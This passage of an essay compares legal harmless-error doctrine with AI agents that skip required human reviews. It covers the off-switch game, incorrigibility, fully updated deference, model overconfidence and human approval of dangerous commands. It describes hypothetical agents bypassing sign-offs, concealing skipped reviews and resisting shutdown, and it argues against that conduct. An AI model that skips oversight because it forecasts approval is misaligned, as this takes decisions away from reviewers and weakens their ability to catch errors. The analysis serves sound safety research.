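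Judges show this bias too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described a lawsuit to 167 federal magistrate judges, told different judges that the appeal had ended in different ways, and asked which ending had been the most likely. The judges tended to choose the ending they had been told about. This shows that hindsight affects legal predictions under controlled conditions, but not how many harmless-error rulings hindsight has changed. The agreement between judges and mock jurors suggests that the effect isn't always decisive.

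Hindsight can bias an auditor who later grades an AI agent's forecast of a review, though it can't bias the forecast itself, which the agent makes before the review happens. For example, if a payment reached the right supplier, the auditor will find it easy to believe that the reviewer was always going to approve it.

Another explanation is tunnel vision, in which people settle on one account and then interpret new evidence to fit it. Some of the clearest examples come from courts that already had DNA results. Before Leonard McSherry was sentenced in California in 1988, a test indicated that he was not the source of the semen on the victim's clothing. A better test excluded him again in 1991. As Wetmore describes, the appeal court still called the evidence of his guilt overwhelming, because the victim had identified him and her description of her attacker's house matched his. In 2001 a further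 test matched the semen to another convict, and McSherry was freed. In Larry Holdren's case, a federal appeals court knew that DNA contradicted an expert's testimony about hairs but held that the discrepancy was "at most harmless error".

According to Garrett, courts denied relief to at least twelve of the 200 exonerees after early DNA results had excluded them. Sixteen had trouble getting a test, and judges often cited the evidence of guilt when they refused one. Bruce Godschalk could not get a test at first because his confession contained details the public did not know. That reasoning holds only if the police had not given him the details, and the test was the best way to check.

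These cases make tunnel vision a plausible explanation, but they can't prove it. Garrett could find them only because the defendants turned out to be innocent. A detailed description of someone's house is also real evidence, and a judge who gave it sensible weight would still sometimes be wrong.

The third explanation, which doesn't require the judge to be biased, is that an error can change the rest of the record. A judge who sets the error aside may then rely on evidence that it helped to produce. Idaho police questioned Christopher Tapp repeatedly about the 1996 murder of Angie Dodge and gave him details of the crime. An appeal court agreed that officers had unlawfully obtained the statements he made on four days in January 1997. But it held that using them at trial was harmless because Tapp, in interviews held after those interrogations, had again admitted his involvement and described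 what happened. In 2019 a genetic match led police to another man, who confessed, and the courts cleared Tapp.

A New York court made a similar argument about Jeffrey Deskovic, one of Garrett's exonerees. It found overwhelming evidence of guilt in his own statements, "as corroborated by such physical evidence as the victim's autopsy findings". An autopsy supports a confession only if the suspect could not have learned its findings from the police. If Deskovic learned them that way, his statements and the autopsy were not independent evidence.

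An error can also change how jurors view other evidence, sometimes in the defendant's favor. In Edwards's survey about Bobby Ray Hopkins, one respondent thought that police who would coerce a confession might also have mishandled the DNA samples. That may be why the estimated chance of conviction was slightly lower with the confession than without it. A judge who ignores the confession and weighs only the other evidence will miss such effects, whether they help or hurt the defendant.

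A skipped review can also distort the record, mostly by leaving out what the review would have found. In the example of the fraudster who changed a supplier's bank details, nobody phones the supplier if the agent pays without a review. The auditor then finds a genuine invoice, a matching order and a payment to the account on file, with no sign that anything was wrong.

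## What is lost if a skipped review would have changed nothing?

Judgments that a step made no difference are sometimes wrong, but suppose the supplier agent's forecast is right in both senses. The reviewer would have approved the payment, and a careful review would have found nothing wrong with it. The right firm gets the right amount, so anything the company lost by skipping the review must be something other than a better payment.

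### A dollar for a missing hearing

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), two Chicago students sued school officials for suspending them without a hearing. A principal had seen Jarius Piphus, a high-school freshman, sharing an irregularly shaped cigarette with another student, and believed he smelled marijuana. Piphus denied it but received the usual 20-day suspension. School officials later met his family to explain the suspension, not to find out whether he had smoked anything. Silas Brisco, a sixth grader, was suspended for 20 days for refusing to take off a small earring. His principal thought earrings on boys were a gang sign, but Brisco said his was a symbol of black pride.

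A federal appeals court held that the students should receive substantial damages even if they deserved their suspensions, because being denied a hearing is an injury in itself. The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw hearings mainly as a protection against mistaken punishment, so a student whom the school would have suspended anyway can't claim damages for the lessons he missed. He can claim damages for distress caused by the lack of a hearing, but he has to prove it. The Court required proof because a suspended student may be upset about the suspension itself, and people may not know a procedure was faulty until they talk to a lawyer.

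They still said each student would get nominal damages of up to one dollar, even if his suspension was justified, because the right to a hearing "does not depend upon the merits" of what the person would have argued.

The dollar is better understood as a ruling that the school wronged the students even if they lost nothing. If only the outcome mattered, they should have received no money. Someone who wants to let the agent skip its sign-off could cite the dollar as the approximate value of a futile step, but the amount reflects the students' loss, which might be zero, and not how badly the officials behaved. For some violations of a defendant's rights, called structural errors, the same Court orders a new trial without asking whether they changed the verdict.

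The students also argued that nobody could ever know what a plea for leniency would have achieved. The Court presumed that a trial judge could work this out.

### Objections that survive a correct forecast

English judges have been more suspicious of that presumption. Their favorite passage to quote is from *John v Rees*, a 1969 case about a local Labour Party meeting that broke up in disorder. Mr Justice Megarry wrote that lawyers know of many "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". He added that people resent a decision against them if they had no chance to influence it. His first remark is about accuracy, so it doesn't apply if we assume that the forecast is right. But people can still feel the resentment he described when the decision was correct, because that objection is about fairness.

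Lawyers often quote Megarry. In the Court of Appeal's *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011), the judge who gave the main ruling said he had rejected such arguments more often than he had accepted them, but this time he was persuaded. Sharon Shoesmith ran children's services in the London borough of Haringey, where a small boy had died. After a damning inspection report, the minister responsible for children's services announced at a press conference that he was removing her. The minister relied partly on criticisms that inspectors had made at a meeting that morning, which nobody had put to her.

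The High Court judge accepted that Shoesmith could have said "a good deal" but thought none of it would have changed the minister's mind. The Court of Appeal was less sure. Shoesmith's background was in education, so a deputy with social work experience managed that side of the service day to day. She was also running the service on a tight budget in a deprived area. She might have explained the failings or persuaded the minister to choose one of the milder options his officials had listed.

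In *Regina v Chief Constable of the Thames Valley Police, Ex parte Cotton* (1990), a case about a chief constable's power to dismiss a probationary officer, Lord Justice Bingham gave six reasons for distrusting the argument that a skipped step would have made no difference. He accepted that a lack of harm can be relevant when a court decides whether to grant a remedy, but thought courts should rarely refuse one on that ground. Only some of his reasons depend on the forecast being doubtful.

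| Bingham's reason | Does it still apply if the forecast is right? | Does it apply if the action affects nobody in particular? |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what an unheard person would have said | No | No, because there is nobody to hear |
| What people confidently expect does not always happen | No | Yes, if the forecast might be wrong |
| Decision-makers should stay open to argument | Yes, if the result is certain only because their minds are closed | Yes |
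| A court may stray into judging the merits, which is someone else's job | Yes | Yes |
| Appearances matter | Yes | Yes, if people find out |
| The person has a right to be heard, and courts should not lightly deny rights | Yes | No |

Bingham's reason about closed minds applies to verdict futility. He thought it would be unfortunate if a complainant's position became weaker as the decision-maker became less willing to listen. A rule that excuses futile reviews would have a similar effect, because an agent's case for skipping review would grow stronger as the reviewer became less willing to listen. An agent can perfectly predict the verdict of a reviewer who approves everything, so the rule would excuse skipping that reviewer first. But this objection disappears if a careful, open-minded reviewer would also have approved.

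He worries about judges deciding the merits partly because they may know less about policing than a chief constable does, and so decide less accurately. He also worries because they lack the authority to make the decision, even if they could predict it perfectly.

Not every judge would let the fairness reasons alone win a case. In *Regina v Chief Constable of Thames Valley ex parte Cotton*, Mr Justice Simon Brown required the complainant to show a "real, as opposed to purely minimal" possibility of a different outcome. A complainant who concedes that the forecast was right fails that test.

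### When an action affects nobody in particular

Shoesmith lost her job, and the students lost days of school. Much of what AI agents do affects nobody in this way. If an agent restarts a server overnight without the required approval, nobody has been denied a hearing, and nobody is left to resent it. The right to be heard doesn't apply, and neither does the reason for awarding a student a dollar in nominal damages.

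Skipping a review takes away the reviewer's authority to decide, even if the review would have changed nothing. Similarly, a neighbor who borrows a car, correctly guessing that the owner would have agreed, still takes away the owner's chance to refuse. How much is lost depends on why the company wanted a person to decide. Most owners would mind more about a car than a ladder, and a company may care a great deal about who releases its money but hardly at all about who restarts its servers.

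Skipping a review can also damage trust, even if the review would have changed nothing. Winslow's *Harmful Use of Harmless Error in Criminal Cases* (1979) describes a federal trial judge who left the bench for four hours during the lawyers' arguments to the jury. An appeals court called this harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, and it may well have made no difference to the verdict. Winslow objected that such conduct could seriously tarnish the courts' image, and that the appeals court should have considered reversing to discourage it. Similarly, if customers learn that a company's AI agents move money without the sign-offs it advertises, they may doubt even the payments that people did review. This objection depends on someone finding out, though, so on its own it would be weakest against an agent that hid what it had done.

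An action may affect many people who can't be identified in advance. Suppose an agent loosens a bank's fraud filter and some customers will lose money. Nobody can say which ones when the agent acts, so none of them can ask for a hearing. A reviewer may be the only person who thinks about them before the change takes effect. They lose nothing from a skipped review if the change is sound, but they are in no position to complain if it isn't.

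### Someone who can explain the decision

In *Shoesmith*, the minister argued that he didn't need to consider whether Shoesmith was personally to blame, because the law made her the one person accountable for the service. The Court of Appeal replied that accountability "is not synonymous with 'Heads must roll'". An accountable person has to explain what happened, and so must have a proper opportunity to explain it.

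The ruling was about someone whose work others were judging, but the same idea applies to the person who approves a payment. If an auditor asks about the payment six months later, a reviewer who approved it can explain what they checked and why they were satisfied, while a reviewer the agent skipped can say only that they would probably have approved it. The agent's log, if it has one, may be more detailed than any reviewer's memory, but it shows why the agent thought the payment was right, not that anyone else agreed.

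The value of a name on the record depends on what the person did. A reviewer who approves hundreds of invoices an hour uses little judgment on each one, and may be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance to catch. Removing that signature could make responsibility clearer. The company could instead name a manager who answers for all routine payments, which would preserve some accountability without requiring a separate decision on each one.

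Reasons are also useful in later cases. Poulin points out in *Tests for Harm in Criminal Cases* (2015) that courts that reject an appeal because any error was harmless often avoid deciding whether there was an error. Prosecutors and other courts then get less guidance about what is allowed. Winslow describes a case from the 1970s in which the Fifth Circuit used harmless error to avoid deciding whether defendants have a personal constitutional right to testify. Some of the judges called this an "abdication" of the court's responsibility. Later defendants still needed to know whether they had that right, even if testifying could not have changed the outcome for this one.

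A finance reviewer's decision can also guide later decisions. If a supplier adds a new freight surcharge, the reviewer may approve it and note that the company will pay such charges up to a certain amount. An agent that correctly predicts the approval and pays without a review leaves the next clerk without that limit. But reviewing the thousandth identical invoice would add almost nothing to what the company already knows.

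### What officials learn from forgiveness

Even if skipping one review does no harm in itself, it may encourage more skipping. *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) helps explain how. Following Jeremy Bentham, it distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to apply the conduct rules. "Do not steal" is a conduct rule, and a rule about when judges should excuse a thief is a decision rule. Dan-Cohen imagines a world of "acoustic separation", in which the public knows only the conduct rules and officials know only the decision rules. Judges in that world could be merciful without tempting anyone to count on mercy.

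The Legal Theory Lexicon (2003) suggests that real judges might try to get the same effect by boldly announcing that ignorance of the law is no excuse, then excusing some ignorant defendants in technical language that only lawyers understand.

The distinction also applies to laws that restrain officials. The rule that police must get a warrant is a conduct rule for the police, and the harmless-error rule is a decision rule for appeal judges. Keeping the two kinds of rule separate is much harder here because prosecutors are lawyers who read the rulings and argue the appeals. The Washington State prosecutor used the harmless-error rule as a conduct rule by repeatedly asking witnesses a forbidden question on the ground that courts always found it harmless.

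Winslow warns that harmless-error rules permit "calculated error", in which a prosecutor risks a mild rebuke to get a stronger case. In 1970 Justice Tom Clark, sitting with a lower court, complained that harmless error was "swarming around the 7th Circuit like bees", and urged prosecutors and police to follow the rules before someone got stung. Five years later, D.C. Circuit judges noted that misconduct by prosecutors was still among the most frequent complaints on appeal, despite the courts' "verbal slaps-on-the-wrist".

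These judges saw the problem up close but did not measure it. The best-known count comes from *Preventable Error* (2010), in which Kathleen Ridolfi and Maurice Possley of the Northern California Innocence Project examined rulings on misconduct by California prosecutors from 1997 to 2009. Courts explicitly found misconduct in 707 cases. They held that it was harmless in 548 of them (78%) and gave the defendant some relief, such as a new trial, in the other 159. In another 282 cases, the courts thought the trial was fair anyway and so did not decide whether the prosecutor had acted improperly, which is the loss of guidance Poulin describes. Ridolfi and Possley also identified 67 prosecutors who had committed misconduct more than once.

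Forgiveness was common and some prosecutors reoffended, but the figures can't show that forgiveness caused the reoffending. Some prosecutors may break rules out of haste or ignorance, and would do so however strict the appeal courts were. The report doesn't compare California with a similar state that forgave less.

William Landes and Richard Posner's *Harmless Error* (2001) presents an economic model of a prosecutor who weighs the benefit of an error at trial against the risk of losing the conviction on appeal. Forgiving errors lowers that risk, so it should encourage errors that help the prosecution. But a prosecutor has little reason to deliberately commit an error that can't affect the verdict, because it doesn't help the prosecution. The danger comes from errors that do help and that a court later mistakes for harmless ones.

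Landes and Posner also studied federal criminal appeals from the late 1990s and found that courts were less willing to excuse prosecutors' deliberate errors than their accidental ones. If prosecutors know this, they should be less tempted to commit errors deliberately in the hope that courts will excuse them. But the finding does not show whether prosecutors respond this way.

Neither study shows that forgiveness causes more errors. A better test would compare behavior before and after a rule change, for example by checking whether English public bodies skipped consultation more often after 2015, when Parliament made such omissions easier to excuse.

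### An agent scored only on results

The economists' reassurance about truly harmless errors doesn't apply to the supplier agent. A prosecutor who breaks a rule to change the verdict gains nothing if the verdict stays the same, but the agent skips the sign-off to save time, and it saves that time whether or not the review would have changed anything.

None of these legal studies tested an AI system, so applying them to AI training is an inference. Suppose a developer trains the agent by scoring its payments. A correct payment earns 1 point if it goes out on time and 0.9 if a review delays it. A wrong payment earns nothing if the reviewer stops it and loses 20 points if it goes out. One payment in 500 is wrong, and the reviewer catches every wrong one.

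An agent that always waits for review will average about 0.90 points per payment, and one that never waits will average about 0.96, so the scoring favors skipping even a review that works perfectly. If the developer raises the penalty for a wrong payment to 100 points, always waiting becomes better than never waiting. But the score still doesn't depend on whether anyone gave permission, so an agent that can tell which payments are safe will do best by skipping the review for those, gaining 0.1 points each time.

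The developer could fix this by deducting points for every skipped review, regardless of how the payment turned out. The deduction must exceed 0.1 points if the developer detects every skip, and 1 point if it detects only one in ten. A symbolic penalty may not be enough. In *Carey*, the U.S. Supreme Court made the related assumption that the threat of paying the other side's legal fees, and not just the dollar in damages, would discourage officials from ignoring people's rights. But in *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992), it held that someone who wins only nominal damages should usually get no fees.

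A company that judges its agents only by their results creates the same pressure after training, because an agent that skips reviews will look faster and just as accurate until something goes wrong. Agents scored this way won't necessarily skip reviews, since developers train models on other things too, and the models in Pochampally's tests followed explicit written rules almost perfectly. But a score based only on results would not reinforce that obedience.

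### Delay has victims too

Insisting on a futile step can also hurt people. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley argues in *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017) that American courts are too quick to throw out an agency's decision over a legal error without asking how much the error mattered. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he adds that adding more and more procedures can stop agencies from doing their jobs without making them more legitimate. For example, a court might cancel an agency's limit on a dangerous pollutant because officials left out a procedural step. People who were never given a hearing would then keep breathing the pollutant while the officials started again.

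This argument is strong when an AI system is helping people who need something quickly. If a system prepares emergency benefit payments, and each one waits three days for approval from reviewers who never find a mistake, then 10,000 payments add up to 30,000 days of waiting by people who are short of money. The reviewers could have spent that time on refusals, where they might have caught a mistake. Anyone who values procedure because it protects people has to count the harm caused by these delays too.

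Christopher Walker replied to Bagley in *Against Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law* (2017), defending the courts' usual practice of sending unlawful decisions back to the agency. The traditional reason for that practice, as in *Chenery*, is that Congress gave the decision to the agency. Courts can also limit the delay by leaving a returned decision in force while officials correct the error.

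Bagley is right that procedure has drawbacks courts can easily overlook, and the benefits office in the example has good reason to change its rule. But Bagley's argument is about how courts should treat a mistake afterward and how much procedure agencies should have to follow. It doesn't support letting the system that prepares the payments decide for itself that a sign-off isn't worth the wait.

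The strength of the argument from delay also depends on how long the step would take. In *Shoesmith*, the minister argued that the matter was urgent because children were at risk. The Court of Appeal accepted that there was some urgency, but concluded that letting Shoesmith answer the criticisms need only have added a modest delay. The boy had died more than a year earlier, and Shoesmith was a senior manager, not a front-line social worker who might harm a particular child in the meantime.

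## When does a system's own forecast make a review worthless?

The supplier agent's forecast is only a probability, so the best argument for skipping a review rests on comparing the review's likely savings with its cost.

### Putting a price on a review

The value of a review is the chance that it stops a wrong action, times the loss avoided, minus the cost of the review and the cost of wrong refusals, in which the reviewer blocks a correct action:

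value = (chance of stopping a wrong action × loss avoided) − cost of review − cost of wrong refusals

Suppose each review costs the manufacturer $20 in staff time and delay, each wrong payment costs it $50,000, and the reviewer never refuses a correct payment. Reviewing then saves more than it costs if it stops more than one in 2,500 payments (0.04%).

The review is worth doing even if an agent is 99.9% sure it will change nothing, because a 0.1% chance of saving $50,000 is worth $50, more than twice what the review costs.

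The same formula can favor skipping the review. If a wrong payment would lose only $200, the review has to stop one payment in ten to be worth $20. A company that checks every such payment only to catch mistakes is probably wasting money.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this way of thinking to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that is missing a fact and can either search for it or ask a person. In one worked example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, but if the penalty is 60, it should search until it has failed six times. An agent may therefore be well designed even if it doesn't always ask. But the supplier agent also lacks permission, which it can't get by searching.

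### Doubting the forecaster

Suppose the agent reports a 0.01% chance that a $20 review would stop a wrong $50,000 payment. The review would then save $5 on average, so it looks like a waste.

This calculation assumes the agent's figure is correct. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that the agent's judgment about this payment is faulty, and that if it is, the true chance of the review stopping a wrong payment is 20%. That possibility adds 1/200 × 20% × $50,000, or $50, to the value of the review. The review is then worth about $55 before subtracting its cost, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the agent's forecast is badly wrong.

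On these figures, the company should skip the review only if the chance of a faulty judgment is below about 1 in 670. The agent can't show that the chance is that low by rereading the invoice, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again.

But doubt about the forecaster doesn't justify reviewing everything. If a wrong payment would lose $200, the same 1 in 200 chance of a faulty judgment adds only 20 cents.

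### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a similar choice, in which a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the action's value to the human if the action goes ahead, and zero otherwise.

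Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average. A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 9 on average. The difference of 4 is the average loss that the overseer prevents.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good:

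| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it does better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But their game has no penalty for asking. If asking reduced the payoff by 0.1, the robot should defer when it is 99% sure and act alone when it is 99.9% sure. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks permission before picking up each mug.

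The gain also depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, a gain of only half a point, because a bad booking does little harm.

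Neth also points out that the assistant might mishear the answer. In this example, if it confused "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2% of the time, it would do better not to ask.

Overseers make mistakes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −40, an overseer who missed half of the bad actions and blocked a quarter of the good ones would reduce the value of deferring to 4.75, slightly less than the value of acting alone. The game therefore supports oversight only if the overseer is good enough, and a robot that is certain it is right has a reason to override anyone it thinks might be wrong.

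The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the robot then sometimes does best by avoiding being switched off, even if the human is perfectly rational. But if the supplier agent has read a long email thread that the reviewer hasn't seen, that is usually a reason to add the thread to the reviewer's file rather than to skip the review.

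### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's uncertainty is accurate, so an action it thinks has a 10% chance of being bad does have that chance. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens without this assumption.

In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. One system in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so it will choose the risky action whatever the human says. This loses 50 points in 5% of games, or an average of 2.5 points per game, which is more than the human can gain in the other 95%.

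Giving the human an off switch doesn't help if the system can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty system expects to do better by carrying on. But if the programmers make every system obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and then switch off any system that disobeys. This strategy earns 0.9 points on average.

The fix fails if the faulty system can bypass the off switch. Carey nevertheless argues that people should be able to stop a system as long as one small, verified part of it works, even if its beliefs and goals contain errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise makes safety a separate goal that ranks above the agent's task. The manufacturer could apply Carey's idea with payment software that won't release money without the reviewer's sign-off, however confident the agent is.

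### An agent that has learned all it can

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *updated deference* calls this "fully updated deference". Suppose people tell an AI system to let them shut it down because they know something about its proper goal that it doesn't. The system might do better to learn what they know by watching them, and then pursue the goal itself. If it expects to do this later, it has a reason to resist being shut down now.

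*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a debate about this between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that the argument requires a system that is certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers had ruled out the better goals from the start. Otherwise the system would keep acting cautiously and asking permission. He also thought that a system whose goal was only 0.1% worse than the true one would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves unaided.

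Yudkowsky answered that a system will stop asking once it expects that further evidence isn't worth obtaining, even if it is still uncertain. He also thought that any currently known method for learning human values would end up far from what people want. According to the article, the central question is whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that it can't correct.

A much less dramatic version of this could happen in a finance department. An agent might treat approval as proof that a payment is correct, even though the reviewer never looks at account numbers. Studying 10,000 sign-offs wouldn't reveal the mistake, and studying more would only make the agent more confident.

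The agent also can't be fully updated about an invoice that has just arrived. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a human wanted might lack a crucial fact that the human had. For instance, the finance reviewer might have heard that morning that the supplier's email had been hacked.

### Errors with a common cause

A forecast is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's other mistakes. But the supplier agent uses the same files and reasoning to prepare a payment and to predict the result of the review. If a fraudster has changed the bank details on file, the agent prepares a payment to the wrong account and also predicts that a review would find nothing wrong.

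Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong and the reviewer would catch every wrong one. If a forecaster detects 99% of the wrong payments, about one in 50,000 of the payments it labels safe is wrong, and reviewing one of them is worth about $1. If half of the wrong payments instead come from tampered files that also mislead the forecaster, about one in 1,000 of the payments it labels safe is wrong, and reviewing one is worth about $50.

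If neither forecaster raises false alarms, the first is right about 99.998% of payments and the second about 99.9%. Both rates look excellent, and the company might need to review thousands of payments to tell the forecasters apart. The second agent's stated confidence doesn't help, because a payment based on a tampered file looks to the agent just like a correct one. Its confidence is therefore least informative where a review would save the most.

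Tests of AI models have found shared errors of this kind. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. Even after the researchers adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

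*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models also judge an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as something they just did. When models rated code in a fresh conversation, they rated a working fix above a failing one about 99% of the time. When they rated their own code in the same response that produced it, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because they gave wrong code higher ratings.

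A company can reduce this bias, but not eliminate it, by having the model judge the action in a fresh conversation. The models in *Verification Mirage* judged the answers in fresh conversations and still favored their own errors.

Using several different models may not be enough either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to predict whether they would succeed at 100 difficult programming tasks. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but just 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When told instead to look for bugs in finished work, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of their shared predictions were correct.

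### How well models predict their own mistakes

Kaddour and colleagues also had each model estimate the chance that a finished piece of code was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success on average and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%.

More recent tests show the same tendency. Every model in *Blind Spots* (2026) overestimated its chance of success before starting a task, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. Many wrong answers in the study still came with high confidence.

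These gaps would be much smaller for routine invoices. An agent that is right about 99.8% of payments can't overestimate its accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. But even 0.2 points is five times the 0.04% at which the $20 review starts to pay for itself.

If a model is consistently overconfident, a company can use past results to adjust the model's estimates. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction made GPT's estimates accurate on average. But the correction didn't help identify which pieces of code would fail, because it lowered the estimates without changing their order. When the three models compared a successful piece of code with a failed one, they gave the successful one the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than guessing.

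*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports somewhat more encouraging results. Most of the models tested were better than chance at telling which programming tasks they could do. In one experiment, models chose whether to accept a series of contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but many models overestimated their chances of success and so accepted too many contracts. Some learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even.

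A reasonable estimate doesn't always lead to a reasonable action. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), researchers gave agents fabricated evidence about events that nobody could predict. The agents' stated probabilities changed by 3 percentage points, but the rate at which they chose to act changed by 48. Training on 540 examples about dice and coins reduced one system's failure rate from 54% to 0%, so developers may be able to fix this problem. Until they do, a company should check both whether an agent's forecast is accurate and what the agent does with it.

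### How well models predict human approval

An agent may predict a reviewer's verdict better than it predicts its own mistakes. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that a statistical model could predict fairly well whether people would accept a proposed code change, using only information available at submission. The study recommends using such predictions to decide which changes need attention first, without replacing human judgment.

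Models have had mixed success at predicting decisions on scientific papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a language model recommended whether to accept or reject each of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and matched the actual decision 72.6% of the time. It missed more than half of the accepted papers, but every paper it recommended accepting had been accepted. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports the opposite weakness at the same conference, where models were too positive to reliably predict rejections.

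The perfect record on acceptances is the best evidence here for skipping a review, because an agent would skip only cases where it expects approval. But the reported figures imply only about 60 recommendations to accept, so the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. That is more than 100 times the 0.04% error rate at which reviewing a $50,000 payment becomes worthwhile.

### Errors that are hard to trace afterward

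The company could let the agent skip reviews and rely on its auditor to find out how often the forecasts were wrong. *Harmless AI Error* (Aidid, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Writing about criminal cases, Aidid argues that AI systems make different kinds of errors from people because they process information so differently. For example, a language model converts words into numbers and back. The resulting errors can be hard to anticipate or even detect, which makes it harder for a court to judge whether they affected the outcome.

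Aidid proposes an "AI error threshold", based on arbitrariness, for deciding which of these errors courts can assess with the ordinary harmless-error test. Courts would examine the rest more strictly, much as they treat structural errors.

The supplier agent's auditor could face a similar difficulty. If a clerk misreads an invoice because of a smudged digit, the auditor knows to look for other smudged invoices, but if the agent misreads one for no apparent reason, the auditor may not know which other payments to check. Unlike a court, which can't rerun a jury's deliberations, the auditor can give the agent the same file again and change one detail at a time. But these tests show only how the agent behaves, not what the reviewer would have noticed.

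The company therefore can't learn from the agent's own records whether the chance of a faulty judgment is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000. On the figures above, the $20 review is worthwhile only if the chance is 1 in 200. To estimate that chance, the company needs people to fully review some of the payments the agent considers safe.

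## Does human review of AI still catch mistakes?

Fully reviewing a sample of payments helps only if reviewers notice the wrong ones. Recent evidence suggests that people who oversee AI agents often miss mistakes, which is the strongest reason yet to call some reviews futile.

Much of this evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, the agent used to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

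Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger in it. Testing whether users would stop a dangerous command requires showing them one.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic ran the same commands through its classifier, an automated check that decides whether each action may go ahead.

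| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so some commands were probably harder for both to recognize.

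The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request the more requests they get. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

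There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human review. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while announcing that the classifier would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the bad commands were meant to be obvious.

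Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The AI took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These users were doing their own work, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they had chosen how to run the tool, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

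### When approval is easy to predict

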